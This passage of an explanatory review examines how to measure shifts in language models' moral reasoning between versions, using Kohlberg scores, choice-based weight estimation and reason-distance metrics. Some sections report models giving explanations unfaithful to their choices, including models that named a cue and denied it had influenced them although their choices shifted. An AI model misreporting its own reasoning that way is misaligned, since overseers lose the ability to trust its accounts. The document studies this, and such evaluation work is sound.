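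The 13 models ranged from the small Ministral 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Besides Heinz, the dilemmas were the trolley problem, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered every dilemma under three prompts: a direct question, an instruction to reason step by step, and an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Kasat and colleagues collected three responses for each combination, more than 600 in total, and had another language model assign a stage to each response.

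Stages 5 and 6 made up 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for people. The true figure may be higher than 86%, because the same paper's breakdown by model shows stage 4 only for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, at about 11% each. Stage 4 would then make up roughly 2% of all responses instead of 10%.

The models' average stages differed little, ranging from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B Thinking. The paper describes this range as less than one stage, but it is exactly one, and without the top model it is 0.67. Larger models tended to score somewhat higher. The prompts made no statistically significant difference, with averages of 5.20 for the direct question, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the philosopher prompt. Across the dilemmas, the average varied only between 5.28 and 5.61.

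Kasat and colleagues expected genuine moral reasoning to vary more with the dilemma and to look more like the human distribution. They take the uniformly high stages as a sign that models have learned how mature reasoning sounds. But high scores are also consistent with a model that learned principled reasons from text, and acts on them, without first passing through the stages of a human childhood.

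Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what training rewards. As a partial check, they cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that used a sparser moral vocabulary and probably received less moral training. But its average stage, 5.33, was higher than that of GPT-4o or the general-purpose Qwen3-32B, so the check does little to support the claim that moral training produces the high scores.

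### Whether choices fit the stated principles

Choices that contradict a model's stated principles would be a more direct sign of rhetoric. Kasat and colleagues found what they call moral decoupling in some models, which gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that seemed to fit stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, both trained to reason at length.

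It is hard to know how serious this is, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. One of the paper's analyses treats breaking a rule as the principled action. But nearly all the models followed the rule in the doctor's dilemma, and a doctor may follow that rule and tell the patient the truth for a postconventional reason, such as respect for the patient's right to decide.

Over all the models, moreover, reasons and choices were strongly associated. Kasat and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when knowing the category of a reason says nothing about the choice, to 1, when it determines the choice completely. For n responses in a table with R rows and C columns,

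V = √(χ² / (n × min(R − 1, C − 1)))

where χ² measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. They found V = 0.61. In the simplest case, with two equally common kinds of reason and two equally common choices, this would mean that the reason correctly predicts the choice about 80% of the time. Purely decorative explanations would not do so well.

A sceptic can accept that stated reasons and choices are associated and still deny that the reasons produced the choices. Haidt pointed out that people who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, but that their opposition may have led to the belief. Similarly, a model that chose first and then wrote a fitting justification would also have a high V. Only experiments can settle which caused the other, and some results favour the sceptics. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral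 Choices of LLMs* (2026), for example, models named a cue and denied that it had affected them, although their choices had shifted.

### A scale with no room at the top

Whatever explains the high scores, they make Kohlberg's scale a poor tool for comparing versions. If a model already scores between 5 and 6, its reasons can change a lot without moving the score. Its answers might shift from a patient's right to know the truth to the welfare of all patients, and a judge could place both at stage 5. The scale would detect a drop to reasons based on punishment or self-interest, but training makes such a drop unlikely.

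The remaining differences are also small compared with those the method introduces. The average stage was 5.35 with Llama-3 as the judge and 5.47 with Claude Sonnet, a difference of 0.12, while GPT-4o and Ministral 8B differ by only 0.05. Someone who changed the judge between two versions could therefore mistake a difference between judges for a reason shift.

Machidon and colleagues compared shares of principles, which avoids this problem because no principle is at the top of a scale. The comparison does not answer the sceptics' main objection, since training can change how often a model mentions a principle just as it can raise the stage of its reasoning.

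### Reasons before and after the verdict

If a model's explanations were faithful, it should make little difference whether the model wrote them before or after its verdict. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) tested both orders on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. The groups contained one to five people, who differed in age, gender, social status and fitness.

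Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight types appealed to outcomes (consequentialist), such as saving the most lives or saving the people with the longest left to live. The other eight appealed to duties or rules (deontological), such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The table shows the averages over all models.

| Order | Consequentialist share minus deontological share | Score for saving the larger group (0 to 1) |
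|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then verdict | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| Verdict, then reasons | 0.230 | 0.641 |

About 53% of the reasons models wrote before choosing were consequentialist, compared with about 61% of those they wrote afterwards, even though they saved the larger group less often when they chose first. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that has to choose at once relies on associations in its training data between types of people and outcomes, then constructs a justification from consequences. Some consequentialist reasons, such as a doctor's future contribution to society, don't depend on how many people are saved, so they can support saving one person over five.

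Reasons written before the verdict also fitted the choices better. Across models, the share of a given type of reason generally correlated much more strongly with the score for saving the larger group when the reasons came first. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning before the verdict is more faithful, but note that they cannot establish causality.

The order also changed the verdicts, so some of the difference in reasons may be only because the models were defending different choices. Comparing only the cases in which a model reached the same verdict in both orders would remove this effect.

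The models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer work also finds that the set-up matters. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and varied where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation or the verdict came first. Verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time between structured prompts, whereas repeating an identical prompt changed the verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. The low agreement between prompts may reflect the placement of the instructions as well as the order of explanation and verdict.

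*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) provides some evidence that moral reasoning can affect a model's actions when it comes before them. In the two models whose actions departed from their own moral judgment, thinking about what was at stake before acting brought the action closer to the judgment, and did so more than a non-moral task of the same length. This is hard to reconcile with the view that moral reasoning is always rhetoric. The sceptical case is therefore stronger against explanations written after a verdict than against visible reasoning written before it, so an evaluator comparing two versions should at least have both give their reasons and verdict in the same order.

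### When the rhetoric itself changes

Even if the sceptics are right that a model's explanations are only rhetoric, a change in those explanations between versions would still be evidence that training had changed something. The explanations come from the same parameters and settings as the verdicts, so if two versions' explanations of the same cases differ by more than the noise floor, the versions are not the same model. This is useful to know when a provider can update a model without changing its name.

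Samway and colleagues compared four open models before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the three larger models, the balance of reasons moved towards duties by 0.05 to 0.15, while in the smallest it moved towards outcomes by 0.07. All four models also chose to save the larger group more often after training. The change in reasons correctly signalled that the models had changed, but it came at the same time as the change in choices, so it was not an early warning.

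The stated reasons also gave a poor indication of direction. The three larger models talked more about duties but did not give less weight to the number of lives saved, as a reader might have expected. One likely explanation is that this classification counts treating all lives as equal as a duty, and models that gave this reason more often also tended to save the larger group.

A shift in a model's stated reasons is a stronger warning the less often it occurs in harmless updates. Suppose that 20% of updates lead to changed verdicts later, and that 60% of those first show a shift in stated reasons. If half of the harmless updates also show one, because developers often adjust a model's style, then seeing a shift raises the probability of changed verdicts only from 20% to 23%. If just 10% of the harmless updates show one, the probability rises to 60%. These figures are invented. To settle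 the matter, the sceptics and their opponents would have to measure how often a model's moral vocabulary changes when its later verdicts do not.

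## The case for estimating reasons from choices instead

A third group of researchers avoids the dispute over explanations by not asking models to explain their verdicts. They vary the morally relevant features of a case in a controlled way, record how the model's verdicts change, and calculate how strongly each feature affects them. This gives an estimate of the model's operative reasons. Economists similarly infer people's preferences from their choices (revealed preferences) instead of asking what they want (stated preferences).

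### From choices to weights

The method has four steps:

1. Choose the considerations to study, such as harm and broken promises. Each one gets a variable x that equals 1 if the case contains it and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Write the cases. The simplest design uses paired cases, which add one consideration to a base case. A full factorial set contains every combination, so two considerations need four cases (neither, harm only, promise only and both), and K considerations need 2^K.
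3. Ask for a verdict on each case many times, in separate conversations, varying the wording and the order of the options. If the model answers "wrong" 54 times out of 60, the estimated probability is 0.90.
4. Find the weights that best fit the answers in this formula:

P(wrong) = σ(b + Σ w_k x_k), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The constant b shows how readily the model condemns a case with none of the considerations, and w_k is the weight of consideration k. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and a sum of 0 gives 0.50. The sum is the log-odds of "wrong", ln(P / (1 − P)), and its distance from 0 is the margin of the case. If adding a broken promise raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.90, the log-odds rise from −2.0 to 2.2, so the broken promise has a weight of 4.2.

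Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give a reason for using this curve. A language model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then picks one at random, favouring high scores. Buchanan and Foster prove that when the model must answer with a single token, this rule is exactly the logit model that economists use for human choices. Between the answers A and B,

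P(A) = σ((u_A − u_B) / τ)

where u_A and u_B are the scores and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The method still has to assume that the difference between the scores is a weighted sum of the considerations. In their study of investment choices, a weighted sum of return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in this difference, depending on the model, for the seven open models they tested.

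### Ratios of weights

A version that is merely more decisive has larger weights throughout, so the weights of two versions can't be compared directly. For example, halving the temperature doubles b and every weight. Dividing one weight by another removes this effect.

The correction can be large. Gemma 4 responded to differences in return about 38 times as strongly as the small Llama 3.1 model, but its risk aversion was 0.004, compared with 0.009 for Llama. Buchanan and Foster calculate risk aversion from the ratio of the weight on risk to the weight on return.

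Buchanan and Foster also tested the method on preferences they had installed themselves. They trained two copies of the small Llama model to have risk aversions of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then estimated these values from choices the copies had not seen in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560. Both errors are larger than the reported standard errors suggest, although the paper places the targets within the 95% confidence intervals. The method still told the two copies apart easily. Moral considerations are harder to study than investments, which come with exact numbers for return and risk.

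### A falling probability behind a steady verdict

Suppose that in the old version of a model b is −2.0 and harm and broken promises both have a weight of 4.2. The probability of "wrong" on the promise-only case is σ(2.2), or 0.90. In the new version it is 0.60. The model's most common answer is still "wrong", so the majority verdict hasn't flipped. With 60 answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, and a fall of 0.30 is very unlikely to be chance. With ten answers from each, the standard error would be about 0.18, and the fall could be noise.

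At least three changes could explain the fall. The model may now give promises less weight (2.4, while the weight on harm rises to 4.8), it may have become less decisive (b and both weights shrink by the same factor), or it may have become more lenient about everything (b falls to −3.8).

| | Old version | Promises count less | Less decisive | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(wrong), neither | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
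| P(wrong), harm only | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P(wrong), promise only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P(wrong), both | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| w_promise / w_harm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| b / w_harm | −0.48 | −0.42 | −0.48 | −0.90 |

All four columns have the same majority verdicts, but they imply different future changes. If the model is only becoming less decisive, no majority verdict will flip, because shrinking every number by the same factor cannot change the sign of the sum. If promises are losing weight, another fall of the same size would flip the promise-only case, taking its log-odds from 0.4 to −1.4 and its probability to 0.20. Growing leniency would flip the harm-only case too. Distinguishing these possibilities requires the ratios, because the probability on one case is not enough.

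This makes choice probability an alternative to stated reasons as an early signal. Like stated reasons, it shifts one version before the choice flips and is useful only if the change continues. But it shifts on the same case that is at risk of flipping, whereas the drop in mentions of promises in the earlier example occurred on a different case. It also doesn't depend on the model's explanations being faithful.

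### Estimates from real models

The method has already revealed large changes between versions. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) asked 52 models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. They randomly varied nine factors, such as age, the number of people and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They then calculated how much, on average, changing each factor affected the probability of saving a group.

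On this measure, one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians by 0.7, and the next favoured pedestrians by 0.7. GPT-3.5's preference for people who obeyed the law fell from 0.7 in its March 2023 version to about 0 in later ones, while GPT-4 hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024. These results show that choices alone can identify which consideration has changed. Changes as large as Gemini's are not examples of early warning, though, because they must have flipped many verdicts.

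Summary scores can hide such changes. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) combined the nine effects into a single distance from average human preferences and compared 75 model configurations. Larger models were closer to the human average, and release date made no further difference. But two versions can be equally far from that average in different directions.

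Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used paired cases to study smaller effects. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and produced up to three variants of each. One variant spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. They put each case to 22 models 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the options.

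Most variants made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect. A model that goes from breaking a rule 20% of the time to 30% still follows it most of the time, so comparing majority verdicts would not show the influence of the context.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to personal ties, with a shift of 12.2 points, while most models responded most to consequences. Models that agreed well with people on the base cases did not necessarily respond to the same changes in context as people did. Two versions of a model could likewise give matching answers to the base cases but respond differently to the variants.

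Some features of the study would cause problems in a comparison of versions:

- It measures shifts in percentage points, which depend on the starting point. A move from 0.50 to 0.60 is a change of 0.4 in log-odds, while a move from 0.02 to 0.12 is a change of 1.9.
- The variants about consequences are about ten words longer than the base cases on average, and the study has no control in which the extra words are morally irrelevant.
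- If a model gave no valid answer in one of the question formats, Sauter and Schirmer set its probability for that format to 0.50. A new version that only refused more often would therefore seem to have moved closer to a flip.

In the same study, models with more base cases between 0.40 and 0.60 generally reversed more of their choices when the context changed, which suggests that a probability near 0.50 can be a warning of instability. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few such cases and still reversed many choices, so a probability far from 0.50 does not guarantee stability. These reversals came from changes to the cases, and updating the model might have a different effect.

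### Whether there is a ranking to estimate

The fitting procedure produces weights even for a model that has no stable priorities. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) tests for stable priorities by checking whether a model's choices are transitive. If a model judges betrayal worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disrespect, it should also judge betrayal worse than disrespect. No ranking can reproduce choices that violate this rule.

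Wasson and colleagues used short descriptions of violations of seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, they asked five models which violation was worse. They repeated this at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which made 60 sets of choices. They read the probability of each answer from the model's output instead of sampling answers.

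In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the more probable answer on every pair. Coin tosses would produce a ranking about 0.24% of the time, because 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices form one, so the choices were far from random. But only eight sets followed a ranking with a probability of at least 0.90 on every pair, and only 13 were consistent with a mixture of several rankings.

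Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

Averaging hid these differences. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Someone comparing two versions should therefore estimate the weights separately for each order and severity before combining them, and check any change against the noise floor.

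Buchanan and Foster correct for the order of the options by taking half the difference between the log-odds in the two orders, which cancels a constant preference for the first option. This would not fix a case like Grok's if the effect of order depends on which violations the model is comparing.

The problem may be smaller for other choices and models. In the investment study, between 86% and 100% of the tested triples were transitive. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between tasks and found that more capable models produced fewer inconsistent cycles. Wasson and colleagues also had to switch off reasoning to read the probabilities, so their models answered without deliberation.

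### When one consideration decides everything

Weights are also hard to estimate when a model's choices are too consistent. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, presented at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. One experiment used eight patients, covering every combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day) and health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). Each model judged all 28 pairs of patients in 30 separate runs, and the researchers compared the results with those of 289 people from an earlier study.

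People generally put age before drinking habits, but many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other differences, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Penn State's news report on the study, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), quotes Hosseini as saying that chatbots "fixate on a single factor, like drinking habits".

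Another experiment shows why evaluators need cases in which considerations conflict. It used 14 comparisons, and in nine of them the patients differed in a single attribute. When only age or drinking differed, models mostly agreed with the human majority. They diverged much more when several attributes differed, because they then had to prioritise one over another. A test that changed one attribute at a time could show that both versions of a model favour younger patients and lighter drinkers, without revealing that the versions differ in which attribute they give more weight.

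Dickerson and colleagues report how often each type of patient won but do not fit weights. Fitting weights would not give a definite answer for a model that always follows one attribute. Suppose a model always chooses the patient with the higher total, and age, drinking and health have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Age outweighs the other two combined, so the model always chooses the younger patient. Weights of 100, 2 and 1 lead to the same choices. The weight on age could therefore fall from 100 to 4 between versions without changing any choice, although a fall below 3 would change some. This means a shift can go unnoticed in choices, just as it can in verdicts. The fitting procedure also never settles on final weights for such a model, because larger weights keep improving the fit. Wang and colleagues prevent this in their own study by adding a few artificial, evenly split answers, but the estimates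 then depend partly on those additions.

Across the 14 comparisons, 17.3% of the human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers. The human figure partly reflects disagreement between people, whereas the models' figures come from repeated runs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Sauter and Schirmer found that newer and larger models tended to be more decisive, so decisiveness may be a growing problem for the method.

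One solution is to use cases where the model's answers are mixed. In Buchanan and Foster's analysis, the information from one answer is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the model chooses a given option, so an answer at 0.50 gives about 25 times as much information as an answer at 0.99. Instead of comparing patients aged 30 and 70, an evaluator could compare patients aged 45 and 50 and adjust the other attributes until the answers vary. Another solution is to read exact probabilities, which can reveal a fall from 0.998 to 0.98 that 60 samples would probably miss. Outsiders cannot do this with every model, and Wasson and colleagues left out Claude because Anthropic does not provide these probabilities. A developer with full access could also look for changes in the model's internal states.

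### What choices leave out

People who track stated reasons can reply that this method finds only what the evaluator thought to test. Suppose a new version lowers the weight on broken promises from 4.2 to 2.4 and starts to give disrespect a weight of 1.8. If every broken promise in the test set is also disrespectful, the fit attributes the combined weight of 4.2 to promises, and the evaluator sees no change. But if the new version's explanations start to mention disrespect, the evaluator can write a case in which someone breaks a promise politely. The new version would judge that case "wrong" with probability 0.60, down from 0.90 in the old version.

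Estimated weights can also serve as a check on stated ones. *From Weights to Words* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence in a study of moral dilemmas with 450 participants. A statistical model inferred each person's preferences from binary choices. In one condition, participants saw its three main inferences in words and could confirm or remove each one. An evaluator could similarly use an AI model's explanations to propose considerations and its choices to estimate their weights.

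The number of cases is another difficulty. Covering every combination of the ten principles that Machidon and colleagues used would take 1,024 cases and, at 60 answers each, 61,440 answers per version. Running them is affordable, since Wang and colleagues spent only about $800 on experiments with 20 models. Writing them is harder, because each case has to be believable and must differ from the others only in the intended features.

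Paired cases would reduce the total to 11, but they cannot show how considerations interact. An emergency, for instance, matters mainly because it excuses something else, such as a broken promise. Detecting a wider exception requires an extra term in the formula for the combination of the two, and test cases that contain both. Sauter and Schirmer changed one factor at a time and acknowledge that they could not study such interactions.

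Most of these studies also make models choose between two answers, which can hide a move from "wrong" to "it depends". *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer that two actions are equal or that the choice depends on circumstances, and reports how often they do. A rise in these answers between versions could indicate a change that a forced choice would miss.

Finally, the estimated weights describe how a model judges hypothetical cases, and the model may act differently when it has to carry out its choice. Wang and colleagues think only choices with consequences reveal preferences, so they made each model perform the task it had chosen. A version that gives broken promises less weight in its verdicts won't necessarily break more promises when it works as an agent. Stated reasons have the same limitation, since a model can explain why promises matter and then break one.

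## Do stated reasons change while verdicts stay the same?

Stated reasons can work as an early signal only if they sometimes change while the verdicts stay the same. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, recorded reasons and verdicts on 100 moral cases and found that five models changed the ethical framework they named more often than they changed their verdicts. But the study compared two settings of each model, not successive versions, and some of the changes are probably noise. Comparisons of successive versions have mostly reported either reasons or answers, so the question is still largely open for real updates.

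### How to measure a reason shift

Both versions need identical prompts and settings, including the same cases, the same system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), and the same order for giving the reasons and verdict. Otherwise a difference in their reasons could come from a change in the test.

The evaluator also needs a fixed list of reason categories, chosen before anyone reads the answers. Someone who drew up the list afterwards might unintentionally pick categories that make the new version look different. An "other" category catches unexpected considerations, and if its share rises, the evaluator should read those answers. A longer list captures finer changes but is harder to apply consistently. When two people sorted 100 free-form answers for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, they agreed 66.1% of the time with five categories of blame, and 88.7% of the time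 after the researchers merged these into two.

Either people or a judge model can assign the categories. People doing this should not know which version wrote an answer. A judge model must stay the same throughout, so an open model that the evaluator stores is safer than one whose provider may update it. Kaplan argues that the judge can be imperfect as long as it makes the same mistakes before and after the change, because constant errors cancel out in the comparison. However, the judge will miss a shift towards any kind of reason it always overlooks, such as appeals to gratitude. Errors may also not cancel out if the new version writes in a different style. If its answers are longer and the judge finds more reasons in longer answers, the mix of reasons can seem to change when only the length has.

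A single number can summarise how far apart the two sets of reasons are. The deviation that Machidon and colleagues use is an average over all the categories, so categories that neither version uses dilute it. Half the sum of the differences avoids this problem:

D = ½ × Σ_r |P_new(r) − P_old(r)|

Here P(r) is the share of all mentions that go to reason r. D is the share of mentions that would have to move to a different reason to make the two versions match. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the versions have no reasons in common.

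The comparison should include only cases with matching verdicts, since a version that defends a different conclusion will usually give different reasons. In one of Madur's cases, pushing a stranger off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five workers. The four models that rejected this called their reasoning deontological, while Gemini, which accepted it, called its reasoning utilitarian. If an old version rejected the push and a new version accepted it, the change in verdict would already be visible, so the change in label would not be an early warning.

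Because D compares totals, opposite changes can cancel out. If the main reason moves from harm to promise-keeping in ten cases and from promise-keeping to harm in ten others, D is 0 even though 20 explanations have changed. Evaluators should therefore also count how many cases had a different main reason.

The last step is to measure the noise floor by running one version twice on the same cases and calculating D between the two runs. The noise floor can be substantial even for verdicts. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

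### A worked example

Suppose two versions agree on the verdict in 200 cases, and the judge records one main reason for each answer. The evaluator runs the old version twice and the new version once.

| Main reason | Old version, run 1 | Old version, run 2 | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 45% | 43% | 52% |
| Promise-keeping | 30% | 32% | 21% |
| Fairness | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| Respect | 10% | 9% | 12% |

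For the two runs of the old version, D = ½ × (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.03. The distance from the new version is 0.09 for the first run and 0.12 for the second, or three to four times the noise floor. Most of this distance comes from promise-keeping, which falls from about 31% to 21%.

Two runs of the same version almost never give a distance (D) of exactly 0, because chance raises some shares and lowers others, and D counts both as differences. A D of 0.03 between two versions would therefore not be evidence of a shift here, although someone who had not measured the noise floor might report it as a small one.

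One repeated run gives only a rough idea of the noise. A better test is to run each version several times and check whether the real division into old and new runs produces a larger distance than any other division of the same runs. With two runs of each version, there are only three ways to split the four runs into pairs, so the real division would produce the largest distance by chance a third of the time. With four runs of each version, there are 35 ways to split them evenly, and that chance falls below 3%. With five of each, it falls below 1%.

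The cases must also differ enough from one another. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions but counted each question, not each paraphrase, as one independent observation, because a model's answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be correlated. In his tests, most of the noise came from variability in the tested model's answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

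### The same model with reasoning off and on

Madur tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, first with reasoning off and then with light reasoning on, without changing their trained parameters. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off completely, so Madur compared minimal and low reasoning for that model. The 100 scenarios covered 70 distinct situations. They included 15 trolley problems, 10 current controversies, such as predictive policing and the editing of human embryos, and 25 scenarios about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Ten other situations each appeared in two wordings, and another ten each appeared in three versions that differed only in a person's background.

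The prompt instructed the model to give a verdict, a confidence rating, two or three sentences of reasoning and a one-sentence principle. The model also had to label its own ethical framework as utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other. Contractualism judges an act by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each model answered every scenario three times in each setting, and Madur compared the majority answers.

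The first two columns of figures below are Madur's, and the last is the difference between them. It gives the minimum number of scenarios that kept their verdict but changed their framework. The actual number would equal this minimum if every changed verdict came with a changed framework, and would otherwise be higher.

| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Framework changed, verdict kept (at least) |
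|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 6% |

In all five models, the stated framework sometimes changed while the majority verdict held. These changes largely cancelled out across scenarios, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall shares would have seen little difference. Claude, Gemini and Qwen used each label about as often with reasoning as without it. DeepSeek's utilitarian share rose from 43% to 48% and its deontological share from 46% to 47%, and GPT-5.5 used both labels slightly more. None of these shifts in the totals was statistically significant.

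The models also used very different amounts of reasoning. Claude wrote 33 tokens on average and Qwen 2,639, so the table does not show which model's reasons would change most if all the models did the same amount of reasoning.

### How much of this is noise

Repeated answers also differed when the setting stayed the same. Each of the ten combinations of model and setting had 0 to 7 scenarios where the three answers disagreed on the verdict, and 4 to 22 where they disagreed on the framework. At first sight, this noise could explain all the framework changes in the table, which range from 9 to 19.

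But the two sets of figures count different things. One odd answer out of three counts as disagreement but doesn't change the majority. Suppose a model gives one label with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The chance that three answers disagree is 3q(1 − q). The majority favours the first label with probability m = q³ + 3q²(1 − q), and two separate majority votes differ with probability 2m(1 − m). When q is 0.8, the chance of disagreement is 48% and the chance that the majorities differ is 19%. When q is 0.5, they are 75% and 50%.

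The chance that noise changes a scenario's majority label is at most two thirds of the chance that its three answers disagree. If the answers disagree in 22 scenarios, noise should therefore change the majority label in at most about 15. If they disagree in 4, it should change the label in at most about 3. The corresponding limit for verdicts is about 5.

DeepSeek's 19 framework changes are slightly above the worst-case number expected from noise by this calculation, and Qwen's 15 are right at that limit. The 9 to 11 changes in the other three models could all be noise if their settings were among the noisier ones, or mostly real if they were among the steadier ones. We can't tell which, because Madur reports only the range across the ten combinations. The verdict changes in DeepSeek (8%) and Qwen (9%) are also above the limit for verdicts, while the single changes in Claude and Gemini are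 well within it.

The number of possible answers is another difficulty. A model can change between six labels but only two verdicts, so labels have more room to change. The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the models labelled at least three quarters of their answers utilitarian or deontological. One way to allow for it is to measure agreement beyond chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

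DeepSeek's labels agreed between settings on 81% of the scenarios, and its verdicts agreed on 92%. Given how often it used each label, chance alone would produce about 42% agreement on labels, which gives a chance-corrected score of 0.67. The score for verdicts would be 0.84 if DeepSeek called half the acts permissible, which would make chance agreement 50%, and 0.81 if the split were 70–30. The number of options therefore probably doesn't fully explain why its labels were less stable than its verdicts.

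Even a real change of label can reflect a very small change in the reasons. Many moral cases involve both consequences and duties, and a model that gives them almost equal emphasis has to choose one label. A slight change in emphasis can then switch the label from "utilitarian" to "deontological". A label, like a verdict, can be close to switching, and Madur's data cannot show how close each scenario was.

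A model may also label its reasoning inaccurately. As a rough check, Madur counted typical utilitarian, deontological and other terms in the visible reasoning. The category whose terms appeared most often matched the model's own label in 90% to 92% of cases for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but only 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. The figure for Claude is weak evidence, because only 25 of its 286 reasoning texts contained any of the terms. Claude might write about respecting a person's autonomy without using standard philosophical terms. Madur advises against relying on a model's label without checking it against the reasoning itself. When comparing versions, it would be better to code the reasons in the text.

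Madur's experiment shows that stated frameworks can change while verdicts stay the same, but it compares settings of one trained model, so we can't infer from it how often retraining has this effect. Retraining might change the reasons much more than changing the settings did, or it might change reasons and verdicts together.

### Changes between successive versions

Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, compared two pairs of successive versions, Claude 4 with Claude 4.1 and ChatGPT 4o with ChatGPT 5. They used the second version of the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire based on Kohlberg's theory of moral stages. In one of its five stories, a father considers stealing food from a rich hoarder. In another, a suffering patient asks a doctor for an overdose of painkillers. For each story, the model chose what the main character should do, rated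 12 considerations for importance and ranked the top four. Han and Chua ran the test ten times with each version in the last week of August 2025.

The scores measure the share of ranked considerations that appealed to personal interests and relationships (stages 2 and 3), to laws and established norms (stage 4), or to ideals and fair procedures (stages 5 and 6, the postconventional level).

| Considerations | Claude 4 | Claude 4.1 | ChatGPT 4o | ChatGPT 5 |
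|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal interests | 20.6% | 22.4% | 18.8% | 14.8% |
| Laws and norms | 16.4% | 20.0% | 21.8% | 21.4% |
| Ideals and fair procedures | 63.0% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 63.8% |

Each version's scores add up to 100%, so the distance D applies directly. D is 0.054 between the two Claude versions, 0.044 between the two ChatGPT versions, and 0.058 between Claude 4 and ChatGPT 5, which come from different companies.

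The postconventional share fell by 5.4 points from Claude 4 to Claude 4.1 and rose by 4.4 points from ChatGPT 4o to ChatGPT 5. Both changes were statistically significant. The change in Claude was much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.4 points for Claude 4 and 1.1 for Claude 4.1. ChatGPT 4o varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Neither of the other two rows changed significantly in either family.

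These shifts in what successive versions ranked as important, measured with repeated runs, went in opposite directions in the two families. The test's categories were too coarse to show them. It sorts respondents into seven types, and all four versions came out as the same type in every run.

The study cannot show whether the verdicts stayed the same. Each version had to choose an action before it ranked the considerations, but Han and Chua report only the scores. Claude 4.1 might have given the same advice as Claude 4 for somewhat different reasons, or it might have given different advice about the starving family. Publishing the choices alongside the scores would settle this without further testing.

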